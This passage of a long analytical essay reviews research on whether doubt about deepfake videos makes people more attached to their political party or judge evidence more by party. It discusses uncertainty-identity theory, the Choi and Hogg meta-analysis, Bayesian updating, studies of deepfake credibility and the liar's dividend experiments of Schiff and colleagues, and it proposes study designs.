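Doubt about a clip seems closer to doubt about whether one's opinion is well founded than to doubt about who one is. In *Group Identification as a Means of Attitude Restoration*, Clarkson, Smith and colleagues (2016) tested whether doubt about an opinion also strengthens attachment to a group. They reasoned that a group whose members clearly hold an opinion can reassure someone who has started to doubt it. If so, people should turn only to groups with a known position on the matter.

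In the first experiment, 158 students gave their opinion of a proposal to require identification cards in campus buildings and then listed either two or eight reasons for it. Eight reasons are hard to find, and people who struggle become less sure of their opinion. Certainty averaged 5.64 out of 9 after eight reasons and 6.40 after two. The students then rated how much they identified with one of two groups on a 100-point scale. Those who had listed eight reasons identified more with college students, whom an earlier sample of students had judged to have clear views on the cards, than those who had listed two. Listing eight reasons did not increase identification with "environmentally-concerned individuals", who had no obvious position on the cards.

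The second experiment reversed the roles of the groups. The topic was recycling, and 146 students were told, based on a made-up score, that their reasons for their opinion were either very weak (3 out of 30) or very strong (28 out of 30).

| Group the students rated | After "strong" feedback | After "weak" feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentally concerned individuals | 52.8 | 69.3 |
| College students | 69.3 | 67.0 |

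The 16.5-point difference in the top row is about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect. Students in that row who got the weak score also regained 1.32 points of certainty about recycling by the end of the session. Students who got the same score but rated college students regained only 0.05 points, so being able to identify with a group that shared their view mattered.

These experiments are the best reason to think that attachment to a group could grow without any self-doubt. In the first, Clarkson and colleagues measured self-certainty and adjusted for it, and the effect remained. But the eight-reason task had also made students slightly less sure of themselves, by about half a point, and the researchers list no measure of self-certainty for the second experiment. Being told that one's reasons are "not compelling" might well make a person less sure of themselves.

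The second experiment had no group without feedback, so the low figure of 52.8 may mean that praise weakened students' attachment to environmentalists, not that criticism strengthened it. The effect also depended on the measure. Clarkson and colleagues gave students a 14-item identification questionnaire as well, which breaks attachment into parts such as solidarity and similarity. The feedback did not have a significantly different effect on the two groups for any of those parts. The single 100-point rating is a "feeling thermometer", and people can feel warmly toward environmentalists without seeing themselves as environmentalists.

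Even if the results are right, they would apply to a disputed video only when a party has a clear position on it. The mayor Jim Fouts gave his supporters such a position when he accused his opponents of releasing the tapes, but the Spanish minister who asked for patience did not offer one.

Doubt about a clip can also protect an opinion. A Republican who sees a damaging video of a Republican senator, then suspects it is fake, has less reason to question her good opinion of the senator. By Clarkson and colleagues' reasoning, she wouldn't need her party to restore that opinion. A Democrat who had relied on the video as proof might feel his opinion weaken and look to his own party for support. So the people who become more attached to their party could be those who wanted the clip to be real. Most versions of the claim don't identify them as the people at risk.

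### What the studies add up to

Hogg writes that numerous studies have confirmed the theory's basic prediction, and cites a meta-analysis by Choi and Hogg (2020), which combined the results of many studies into an average. It covered 35 samples with 4,657 participants and produced 40 estimates of how strongly uncertainty goes with identification. Choi and Hogg expressed each estimate as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

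| What people were unsure about | Estimates | Average r | 95% confidence interval | Same effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves, asked or prompted directly | 21 | .14 | .04 to .25 | 0.28 |
| A task, or something similarly indirect | 7 | .23 | .12 to .34 | 0.47 |
| What their own group stands for | 12 | −.26 | −.44 to −.06 | −0.54 |
| All combined | 40 | .08 | −.01 to .18 | 0.16 |

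The last column converts r into the difference between an unsure group and a sure group of equal size, with the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²). For r = .14, this gives 0.28 / 0.99 = 0.28.

The overall average effect of .08 isn't statistically significant, and uncertainty accounts for less than 1% of the differences in how strongly people identify with their group. This doesn't refute the theory, because the theory predicts both positive and negative effects, and the average combines them. But uncertainty doesn't always strengthen people's attachment to their group. It can also weaken it, depending on what they are uncertain about.

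The negative row makes sense because groups reduce self-uncertainty by offering a clear picture of their members. Someone who no longer knows what the group stands for gets little from it and may turn to a group with a clearer picture. However, most of these 12 estimates come from studies that measured both attitudes without manipulating either, and people may describe a group as unclear because they already feel detached from it. The four estimates from experiments range from −.47 to .11.

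This row matters for deepfakes because many of them imitate politicians. Democrats in Texas who saw the AI-generated James Talarico talk about God and biological sex, and could not tell whether he meant it, might have become less sure what a Democrat stands for. The theory would then predict weaker attachment to the party. The same would hold for Republicans who saw a fake of their own leader. So even if doubt about a clip affects people's sense of identity, it could either strengthen or weaken their attachment to their group.

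Choi and Hogg also list the result of each study, and these results are a reason for caution about the positive rows. In the top row, the four largest correlations, from .49 to .51, come from samples of 51 to 90 people, while the four samples with more than 200 people have correlations of −.15, −.05, −.04 and .08. The second row shows a milder version of this pattern. Its smallest sample (56 people) has the highest correlation, .47, and its three largest have .12, .13 and .16. Such a pattern would appear if small studies were published mainly when they found an effect. The larger studies may also have differed in other ways, such as which groups they asked about. Choi and Hogg tested for publication bias and concluded that it was not a problem, but their test came fairly close to the usual significance threshold (p = .092).

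Mullin and Hogg divided 96 participants among eight conditions, with about 12 in each. Averages from groups that small vary a lot by chance.

The entry for Hogg and colleagues' party study is a correlation of 0, meaning that self-uncertainty did not raise party identification on average. It did raise identification among supporters who saw their party as a tight unit, which suggests that it lowered identification among the others. Partisans in general would retreat to their party only if most of them saw it as a tight unit. That may be truer of American parties now than it was in 2007, but researchers would have to measure it.

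Independent replications would help show how reliable the effect is, and there is one in consumer research. In *The Uncertain Self*, Savary and Dhar (2019) had people write about parts of their lives that made them feel certain or uncertain about themselves, and reported that this affected whether they kept or took up magazine subscriptions that fit their identity. In 2020, Simmons and Nelson repeated one of the experiments for Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioral research. They published their plan in advance, used three times as many people, and found no effect.

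This is not a direct test of Hogg's theory, because it measured magazine subscriptions rather than group identification. But the writing task closely resembles the one used in many of his experiments. Either the task doesn't reliably change how people feel about themselves, or it does but the feeling doesn't affect magazine subscriptions. If the task is unreliable, the evidence in the top row of the table is weaker.

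### From the self to a video

The claim about deepfakes assumes that doubt about a recording causes self-uncertainty. None of these experiments tested that assumption, and Hogg does not assert it. He writes that his theory concerns self-uncertainty, "not uncertainties that do not reflect on or involve self-conception".

The best argument for the link comes from the laboratory tasks with pictures, where participants who were unsure about images, not about their lives, still identified more strongly with their groups. But Choi and Hogg explain why an ambiguous picture could matter so much there. The participants were psychology students in a psychology laboratory, and the researchers assumed that doubt about their answers would make them doubt themselves. A student may well think a psychologist's puzzle reveals something about her, but someone who scrolls past a suspicious clip at home has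 no such reason for self-doubt and can move on.

By Hogg's account, *Domains of self-uncertainty and their relationship to group identification* (Hogg and Mahajan, 2018) found that self-uncertainty strengthened identification most when people were unsure of themselves as members of a group. A clip that might be fake should seldom cause that kind of uncertainty, or any self-doubt, though there are exceptions. Someone mocked for sharing a fake might question his own judgment. Someone who concludes after many such clips that she can no longer tell what is real in general has a doubt that is partly about herself. And a committed activist may feel that an attack on her party's leader is an attack on her.

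AI may also strengthen party loyalty without deepfakes playing a part. Hogg names automation among the possible causes of self-uncertainty, so people whose jobs are threatened by AI may feel less sure of themselves and become more loyal to their party. If news stories also make these people worry about deepfakes, a survey would find that people worried about deepfakes are more attached to their party, even though deepfakes hadn't caused the attachment.

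Even if doubt strengthens attachment to a group, the theory does not require that group to be a political party. Hogg expects people who have several separate identities and feel uncertain about one to rely more on another that matters to them. An unsure viewer may therefore identify more strongly as a nurse, a Baptist or a Texan.

### How large the effect could be

Suppose nonetheless that doubt about a video works exactly like the uncertainty in the laboratory. A rough calculation then gives an upper range for the effect of a single fake. Vaccari and Chadwick found that a deceptive cut of the Obama video left about 8.5 more people in 100 unsure than the full version did. If each of those people identifies more strongly with a party by 0.28 to 0.47 standard deviations, and nobody else changes, the average shift in the whole audience is:

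0.085 × 0.28 = 0.024

0.085 × 0.47 = 0.040

That is 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations. It would be about half a point to one point on the 100-point scale in Clarkson and colleagues' recycling experiment, where the standard deviation was about 24 points.

Nearly every assumption behind this calculation favors a larger effect. It equates ticking "I don't know" about a clip with spending several minutes writing about the uncertainties in one's life. It attributes the whole 8.5 points to the fake, though Vaccari and Chadwick had no group that saw no video. It assumes that all the new attachment goes to a party, though the party study found no average effect. It also uses people whom the experiments had made unusually sure of themselves as the normal baseline. Correcting only this last assumption, with figures from the pilot test, would lower 0.024 to about 0.013. If doubt about a clip turned into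 self-uncertainty in only one viewer out of five, the original range would fall to between 0.005 and 0.008.

Repeated exposure could make the effect larger. By the same calculation, it would be 0.08 to 0.14 standard deviations if a long run of fakes and warnings left 30 more people in 100 unsure, and 0.28 to 0.47 if everyone became unsure. Shifts might also add up across episodes, and Hogg expects the worst consequences when self-uncertainty is extreme and long-lasting.

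The effect may be smaller than that. Laboratory studies typically measure identification soon after the prompt, and Choi and Hogg left out studies of how central a group is to a person's self-image over the long run, so their averages are weak evidence of whether the attachment lasts. People may also get used to doubtful clips and stop caring about them. Someone who assumes that everything online is fake no longer has any uncertainty for a group to resolve.

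An experiment in India came closer to testing deepfakes themselves. Neyazi, Tan and Kuru, in *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (2025), gave 1,627 people news stories that differed in how they covered the growing use of deepfakes in the 2024 national election. Reading that the other side's campaigns were using deepfakes did not polarize attitudes toward the coalitions, the parties or their leaders, even among people who approved of candidates using AI. One might have expected polarization, since the story accuses the other side of deception and so gives people a partisan reason for anger as well as doubt.

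The result counts against large effects, but it can't rule out small ones. If half of the 1,627 people had read one story and half another, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The shift calculated above is a sixth to a third of that size. With more versions of the story, the experiment would have been less sensitive. Neyazi and colleagues also measured how people felt about parties, and someone can dislike the other side more without feeling closer to their own. Other work on deepfakes has mostly measured different outcomes, such as trust in news or, in *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility*, media cynicism.

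Detecting an average shift of 0.02 to 0.04 would take roughly 10,000 to 27,000 people in each of two groups. A smaller experiment could first test whether doubting a clip makes people less sure of themselves, by telling a randomly chosen half of the viewers who doubt a clip whether it is genuine and then asking both halves how sure they feel about themselves. Viewers who never doubted the clip would be left out, so they wouldn't dilute the effect, and about 400 people in each half would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If both halves turned out equally sure of themselves, doubt about recordings would not strengthen party attachment through self-uncertainty. That would leave only the route that Clarkson and colleagues proposed, through doubt about one's opinions.

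## Testing whether people judge doubtful footage by party

People can judge a clip by party without feeling any closer to their own party. A viewer who can't tell whether a video of a governor taking cash is genuine may decide based on the governor's party. To test this, researchers show viewers genuine and fake clips and vary which party each clip helps. A clip is congenial to a viewer if it flatters her party or embarrasses the other one, and uncongenial if it does the reverse.

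Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used this design with written statements about politics and vaccines. They distinguish three reasons why someone might accept a false item. The person may be bad at telling true from false (low discernment), may accept nearly everything (the opposite of general suspicion), or may accept whatever suits their side and reject whatever doesn't (myside bias). For clips about politicians, myside bias amounts to a partisan lean.

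Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a viewer judges these shares of clips to be genuine:

| | Genuine clips | Fake clips |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 80% | 50% |
| Uncongenial | 50% | 20% |

On signal detection theory's bell-curve scale, 80% becomes 0.84, 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −0.84. Her discernment (d′) is 0.84 in both rows, so she tells real clips from fake ones equally well whichever side they hurt. Her acceptance threshold is minus the average of the two positions in a row, which is −0.42 for congenial clips and 0.42 for uncongenial ones. Her partisan lean is the difference between the thresholds, 0.84.

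If a viewer accepts 80% of genuine clips that flatter her party and 50% of genuine clips that embarrass it, a researcher who showed her only genuine clips could not tell whether she favors her party or is worse at recognizing genuine footage that embarrasses it. A warning that made her more suspicious in general would raise the amount of evidence she needs before accepting either kind of clip, and by the same amount. A warning that made her more partisan would raise it only for clips that embarrass her party.

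### Genuine clips and fakes

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) ran two experiments with professionally made deepfakes. A Washington University in St. Louis news release, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, describes a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans surveyed in fall 2020.

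In one experiment, people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about candidate Elizabeth Warren. A professional impersonator acted it out, and the researchers presented it as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or an undisguised skit. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the headline 42%.

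In an earlier draft, which the journalism site Nieman Lab quoted, these figures were 47%, 48% and 43%, and 30% of the people who saw the skit thought it more likely real than not. Much of the deepfake's success may therefore have come from inattention, or from people's readiness to believe the story, rather than from the forgery. Republicans believed the scandal more often than Democrats did, but the format made little difference within either party.

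In the other experiment, the same people watched eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Party made a large difference to how they judged some of the genuine ones:

| Genuine clip | Republicans who judged it authentic | Democrats who judged it authentic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a deal after the election | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19 | 81% | 58% | 23 points |
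| Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong (draft figures) | 51% | 87% | 36 points |

Nieman Lab reported that Republicans and Democrats did almost equally well on the deepfakes. Lucas attributes the gap to motivated reasoning, and he and his colleagues warn that the existence of deepfakes may discredit real media.

A simple partisan lean, however, should affect fakes too. In the Obama row, Democrats' acceptance is 0.84 lower than Republicans' on the bell-curve scale. If Democrats were that much less willing to accept anything that hurts a Democrat, a similar fake that fooled 40% of Republicans would fool about 14% of Democrats. Barari and colleagues found no such gap for the fakes, so something about the genuine clips must have mattered.

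One possible explanation for the gap between the parties is that people remembered the genuine clips, which had been in the news and in some cases gone viral. According to the draft, this exposure should have made everyone more likely to recognize them, but partisan outlets may not have replayed them equally often. A Republican may have seen the Obama clip dozens of times and a Democrat once or never, which would produce a gap even if neither was biased when judging the clip.

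The choice of fakes may also have limited the differences between the parties. People most often caught the fake in which Trump announced his resignation (89%) and least often caught the one in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan (21%). The parties can't differ much over a fake that hardly anyone believes, and they have little reason to differ over one that makes nobody look bad.

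Partisan gaps do appear for other fakes, such as the Warren scandal. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), about 200 people rated how believable they found statements in deepfakes of President Biden. Republicans found them more believable than Democrats or independents did. Party accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ratings and political ideology for about 23%. The finding that party matters only for genuine clips may therefore depend on the clips used in the experiment that produced it.

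Nieman Lab also objects that people can use "fake" to mean "unfair". A Democrat who saw a clip of Trump urging caution may have known that the speech took place but still called the clip fake because she thought it misrepresented how he had handled the pandemic. Asking separately whether someone altered the clip and whether it gives a fair picture would reduce this problem.

The party gaps in the table come from people who already knew that some of the clips were fake, so they don't show how large the gaps would have been among people with no reason to suspect anything. Barari and colleagues told some participants before the task whether they had seen a deepfake in the earlier feed, and gave some a short media literacy lesson. These interventions only sometimes weakened the effects of deepfakes. If they also widened the party gap on genuine clips, that would be direct evidence that doubt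 makes people more partisan.

### Party against truth in headlines

Researchers have studied written headlines more than video. In *When politics trumps truth* (2024), Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues showed real and fake headlines to 630 supporters and opponents of Trump before the 2020 election, then checked the results on another 1,100 adults. People's belief in a headline depended more on whether it suited their politics than on whether it was true, which the researchers call "concordance over truth".

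Stanford's article on the study, *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, also reports that the bias was stronger for real news than for fake news. People were more prone to reject true stories they disliked than to accept false ones that suited them, much as Barari and colleagues' viewers rejected genuine clips. The strongest predictors of bias included extreme views of Trump, a one-sided media diet and the belief that one's own side is objective.

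Earlier research had reached the opposite conclusion, with a 2021 review estimating that truth had more than four times as much influence as political fit. Geoffrey Cohen, senior author of the newer study, attributes the difference to its methods. His team invented its fake headlines (such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion"), hid the news source, and told participants the study was about memory and communication. People who don't know a researcher is testing their judgment may be less careful, as they often are online.

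But the comparison also depends on which headlines researchers choose. Readers can judge only how plausible a headline sounds, so truth will seem to matter a lot if the true headlines are unsurprising and the false ones absurd, and hardly at all if the true ones are strange and the false ones mundane. Neither the fourfold figure nor its reversal is therefore a fixed fact about people.

A more useful test measures how party changes each kind of judgment. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* did this with statements by politicians. When a statement fitted participants' ideology, they were much more likely to call it true whether or not it was (an effect size of about 0.66), but only slightly better at telling true from false (about 0.08).

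### Motivated reasoning or ordinary updating

A partisan lean can come from motivated reasoning or from ordinary updating, in which people treat the evidence fairly but end with different beliefs because they started with different ones.

Bayes' rule describes ordinary updating. A person multiplies the odds that something happened by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the thing happened than if it didn't. Suppose one viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a senator took a bribe, and another thinks there is a 60% chance. Both see a clip of the senator taking it.

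Suppose such a clip would surface in 60% of the cases where a senator took a bribe and, before deepfakes, in 3% of the cases where he hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 3 = 20. The doubtful viewer starts at a 20% chance that the senator took a bribe, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 5, a probability of about 83%. Now suppose fakes become so common that a clip would surface in 20% of the innocent cases. The ratio falls to 60 / 20 = 3, and the same viewer ends at odds of 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

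| Belief before the clip | After a clip with a ratio of 20 | After a clip with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.3% | 42.9% |
| 60% | 96.8% | 81.8% |
| Gap: 40 points | 13.4 points | 39.0 points |

The two viewers start 40 points apart. Video they can rely on narrows the gap to about 13 points, but a doubtful clip leaves it at 39 because it moves them both about 22 points in the same direction. Neither viewer is biased, and neither has become more partisan. The gap remains because fakes stopped the footage from bringing them together.

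Under ordinary updating, doubt about a clip can also narrow the gap between viewers. Suppose the accusation is far-fetched, and the two viewers start out 1% and 10% sure that it's true. A clip with a ratio of 20 takes them to 17% and 69%, 52 points apart. A clip with a ratio of 3 takes them to 3% and 25%, 22 points apart. The gap is smaller because the weaker clip gives neither viewer much reason to believe the accusation.

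In the bribery example, the parties disagree more about the same evidence than they otherwise would, so the last step of the claim about deepfakes comes true. Whether viewers have retreated to in-group trust depends on where their starting beliefs came from. Someone who thinks the senator is honest because he is a Republican is using party as a group cue, and relies on it more when the clip is weak evidence. But a viewer who has followed his career for years is relying on what she knows about him.

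### Telling the explanations apart

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports an experiment in which ordinary updating predicts no partisan difference. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions, on topics such as crime under Obama, by giving a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. Each then received a message that the truth was higher or lower than their answer, and judged whether it came from a True News source, which is always right, or a Fake News source, which is always wrong.

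Someone who thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely learns nothing about the source from either message. Participants nevertheless thought messages favoring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that went against it. The standard error was 0.6 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was significant on eight of the nine political topics, and the findings replicated in a preregistered study a year later.

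Thaler models motivated reasoning by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

log odds afterwards = log odds before + log of the likelihood ratio + motive

If people start at even odds, the 9 points correspond to trusting congenial messages 54.5% of the time and uncongenial ones 45.5%. The motive then multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2 (54.5 / 45.5), as a weak piece of evidence would. If the 20% viewer in the bribery example supports the senator's party and the 60% viewer opposes it, a motive of this size would widen the gap between them from 39 points to 46 after the doubtful clip, and from 13 to about 17 after the trustworthy one. Most of the disagreement over the doubtful clip would therefore come from the viewers' starting beliefs, although the motive adds about twice as many points there as it does after the trustworthy clip.

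Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, object that people seldom get news in this artificial form. They varied the order of information, which shouldn't change the conclusion of someone who updates their beliefs in the ordinary way. They gave participants reasons for or against real ballot propositions and told them, before or after the reasons, which party's supporters endorsed each proposition. If people interpret reasons to suit their party, an endorsement should matter more when they learn it first. Endorsements learned first didn't matter more, although endorsements from a person's own party had more than twice the influence of a favorable reason.

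In a follow-up study, Little and Nunnari had people argue for or against a proposition, with no information about parties. Those arguing in favor were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote yes when they learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely when they knew it from the start. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics arises mainly when people are arguing. People may therefore judge a suspicious clip fairly when they scroll past it but not when they are arguing about it in the comments.

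The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Thaler asked about topics that Democrats and Republicans already cared about, such as guns and racial discrimination. Little and Nunnari chose propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties, so participants may have had little reason to prefer one answer. A recording of a party's leader in a scandal seems closer to Thaler's topics.

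Stronger reasoners don't seem to be consistently more biased toward their party when they judge evidence. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated beliefs with those that unbiased updating would produce. It found that analytic thinkers came closer to the unbiased answer, with little sign that they strayed further in their party's favor. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that cognitive ability usually helped people accept news that contradicted their positions, but made motivated reasoning worse on some topics.

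Research on personality hasn't settled the question either. Hubeny and colleagues measured traits that should predict myside bias if people are protecting their feelings or their group, such as neuroticism and identification with like-minded people. They also measured traits that should predict it if strong prior beliefs are the cause, such as grandiose narcissism, which centrally involves overconfidence. No trait predicted myside bias reliably across their two studies. This also counts against the idea that doubt works by strengthening attachment to a group, because people who felt more attached to like-minded others didn't consistently judge information in a more partisan way. But the studies were small, and the political one aimed for about 250 people, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.18 but not a much weaker one.

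### How doubt itself might add to the lean

Doubt could make a motive stronger, though none of this shows that it does. *Sorting fact from fiction* found more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones, and less among people who trust institutions. If a clip that nobody can verify works like a complex topic, and deepfakes also lower trust in institutions, both findings would predict more motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari mention recent studies suggesting that people bend their reasoning more when they are confused. In one, people made basic addition errors that led to pleasant beliefs.

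Doubt may also change how people weigh evidence even when party plays no role. In theory, someone who thinks a source is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time should treat it as right 70% of the time. In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, laboratory participants reacted less than that to sources of uncertain accuracy. If viewers treat doubtful clips the same way, they will stay closer to what they already thought than they should. In the bribery example, treating a ratio of 3 as if it were 2 would leave the viewers at 33% and 75%. That 42-point gap is wider than ordinary updating would leave, even though the bias favors neither party.

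Viewers in doubt can also use cues unrelated to party. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the perceived credibility of deepfakes*, ran two experiments with 518 people and found that deepfakes seemed more credible when the account behind them had more followers and the video was more popular. Shin (2026), in *Seeing through the fake*, found that people judging deepfakes often rely on shortcuts, such as how many others seem to approve, over careful analysis. They judged authenticity better when they had relevant cues and a clear explanation. A popular fake could therefore convince supporters of both parties. But if people mostly see what their own side shares, popularity also becomes a party cue.

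### Varying doubt and group cues together

To test whether doubt makes people rely more on party, an experiment has to vary both doubt and party. The closest test, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), varied doubt and a speaker's accent. Its 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. One group saw no video, and the others watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast named a local politician as the driver. She spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, and half of the viewers first read that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely to be false.

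The warning lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but viewers who had read it still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video. Viewers found the Indian-accented woman slightly more credible, and the warning worked about equally well for both accents. Spearing and colleagues had expected viewers to trust her less, because a foreign accent can mark a speaker as an outsider, and to heed the warning more when she spoke. They suggest that people may notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when they know the accent well.

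This result is weak evidence against people falling back on group cues, because the accent did not work as the researchers intended. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an interaction of f = 0.1, which they call small. With two accents and two warning conditions, an interaction of that size means the warning's effect differs by 0.4 standard deviations between the accents.

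Researchers could repeat the design with party in place of accent. Viewers would see a clip of an invented mayor, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican, and half would first get a warning that the clip may be a deepfake. If doubt increases reliance on party, the party label should matter more to viewers who got the warning. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the label's effect would take roughly 3,100 people, or fewer if each person judged several clips. Researchers could also vary doubt by changing how many of the clips are fake. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* did this with speeches by Biden and Trump and 2,215 participants, and found no significant effect on discernment, though people's partisan lean can grow while their discernment stays the same.

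Motivated reasoning and ordinary updating can both predict that the label matters more when the clip is weak, so even a clear result from the experiment with the mayor would not separate them. Thaler's method could. Each viewer would estimate how much money the mayor took from a developer, choosing a figure she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She would then hear a recording in which an aide says the real amount is higher or lower than her figure, and judge whether the recording is genuine. The researchers would tell some viewers that one recording in ten is fake, and others that half are.

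Viewers would also have to know that a genuine recording always points toward the truth and a fake always points away from it. Outside the laboratory, a Democrat may reasonably expect fakes about Democrats to make them look bad, so she can treat a damaging clip as some evidence of forgery and doubt it without bias. The rule removes that reason for doubt.

An unbiased viewer would then trust "higher" and "lower" equally, whatever the mayor's party and however many recordings are fake. Motivated viewers would lean toward the figure that suits their side. The researchers would have to compare this lean in log odds, not percentage points, because a motive that multiplies or divides the odds that a recording is real by 1.2 produces a gap of 9 points when half of the recordings are fake but only about 3 when one in ten is. If the lean in log odds were larger among viewers who expected more fakes,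 doubt would be strengthening motivated reasoning. If it stayed the same, any extra disagreement over the mayor's clip would come from people's starting beliefs, or from the same motive having more effect when the evidence is weak.

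## Testing whether a false claim of fakery pays

A politician caught on a genuine recording can create doubt by calling it fake. To test whether this helps him, researchers can show people a real scandal, vary only his reply, and ask whether they would still support him.

In five experiments with 15,287 American adults, Schiff and colleagues tested whether a false claim of fakery helps a politician. They used real offensive or embarrassing remarks by two Democrats (Jesse Jackson and John Murtha) and two Republicans (Tim James and Todd Akin). They chose politicians who were neither in office nor running for it, to avoid influencing real votes.

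The researchers wrote two false replies, modeled on denials like those of Alfonso Dastis and Jim Fouts. In the "uncertainty claim", the politician calls the story false and adds that there is now so much misinformation that "you can't know what's true". In the "rallying claim", he says his opponents would say anything to hurt him, but "my supporters know who's really on their side". Williamson quotes both lines in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*.

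The uncertainty claim gives people a reason to doubt the story without mentioning sides. If doubt alone makes people fall back on their party, this claim should push Democrats and Republicans apart. If people first need to hear whom to blame, only the rallying claim should have that effect.

| When | People | Scandal shown as | What the politician did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Stayed silent, or made the uncertainty claim or the rallying claim |
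| Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Stayed silent or made the uncertainty claim (some people then read a fact-check); for a second scandal, stayed silent or made the rallying claim |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Made the uncertainty claim, denied the story plainly or apologized |
| November 2022 (repeat of February 2021) | 4,432 | Text or video | Stayed silent, or made the uncertainty claim or the rallying claim |
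| November 2022 (new question about belief) | 2,838 | Text | Stayed silent, or made the uncertainty claim or the rallying claim |

After the reply, people said how strongly they agreed that they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. Schiff and colleagues combined the four answers into one index of support. They also asked whether people believed the story and whether they trusted the media.

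Among people who had read about the scandal, both claims raised support for the politician compared with silence, the uncertainty claim by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments and the rallying claim by 0.21. In February 2021, about 44% of people said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% after a false claim. In the 2022 repeat, the share was 58% after silence and about 49% after a false claim.

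These gains came from a single short statement, which people read immediately after learning of the scandal. Outside a survey, a denial may arrive days later and compete with other coverage. Schiff and colleagues accept that their experiments may therefore overstate the real effect.

### Supporters and opponents of the politician

The rallying claim raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among co-partisans, as Schiff and colleagues had expected, but it also raised support by 0.17 among out-partisans. The uncertainty claim worked no better on independents than on co-partisans.

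Party loyalty can't fully explain why a politician gains by blaming a scandal on his opponents, because supporters of the other party also thought better of him. Their gain was about 60% as large as the gain among his own party's supporters (0.17 versus 0.28), which leaves roughly 40% of his own supporters' gain for loyalty to explain. Even that difference is fragile, since it was statistically significant in the full sample (p = 0.028) but not among the people who passed both attention checks (p = 0.159).

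However, out-partisans did not become supporters. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*, the supplement to the article, gives the answers to one question, whether people would support the politician. These are the figures for written scandals in the 2022 repeat:

| | After silence | After the uncertainty claim | After the rallying claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-partisans who agreed | 23% | 40% | 36% |
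| Co-partisans who strongly disagreed | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Out-partisans who agreed | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Out-partisans who strongly disagreed | 72% | 55% | 59% |

Many people in the opposing party moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", which would change few votes. People in the politician's own party moved from undecided to supporting him, which could decide whether he survives a primary. So the same lie can soften opponents and still help him more among his own party.

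The supplement's figures can also be used to test for retreat by checking whether the gap between the parties grows. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the gap between co-partisans and out-partisans in the 2022 repeat was 1.39 points after silence, 1.53 after the uncertainty claim and 1.62 after the rallying claim. The gap was also larger after both claims than after silence in the February 2021 experiment and in the November 2022 experiment on belief. Across these six comparisons, the increase ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 points.

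Each of these averages comes from only about 100 to 260 people, so no single comparison means much. The six comparisons aren't independent, because the two claims share the same silent group within each experiment. But they all point the same way, and three of them involve the uncertainty claim, which did not mention sides. They are the best evidence in these experiments that doubt makes people rely on party, but that evidence is weak. The increase is small next to the gap that already existed in 2022, and co-partisans may have been readier to accept any excuse.

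Loyalty might also matter more for politicians who are still active, a possibility Schiff and colleagues raise. A voter is less attached to Todd Akin, years after his career ended, than to her party's current leader.

### Whether people believed the denial

The claim about deepfakes is mainly about how people judge evidence, not whether they support a politician. In three of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues found no consistent effect on belief. They had asked whether people believed "the story about the politician", and they suspected this was ambiguous because after a denial the story could mean the scandal or the politician's version of it. In the last experiment they quoted the remark and asked whether the politician had really said it. When the politician stayed silent, 44% of people believed he had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim.

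With this clearer question, the partisan gap in belief narrowed. In the silent group, out-partisans believed the scandal about 0.50 points more than co-partisans on the five-point scale, after adjustment for party, age, education and other traits. The gap was 0.43 points after the uncertainty claim and 0.32 after the rallying claim, because the claims lowered belief more among out-partisans. The narrowing could be due to chance, but the experiment gave no sign of the wider gap we would expect if deepfakes push people to trust only their own side.

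The gap in support therefore grew while the gap in belief, if anything, shrank. One explanation is that out-partisans believed the scandal more to begin with, so they had more belief to lose, but losing some of it didn't make them like the politician much. Co-partisans may have already wanted to support him and needed only something to say in his defense.

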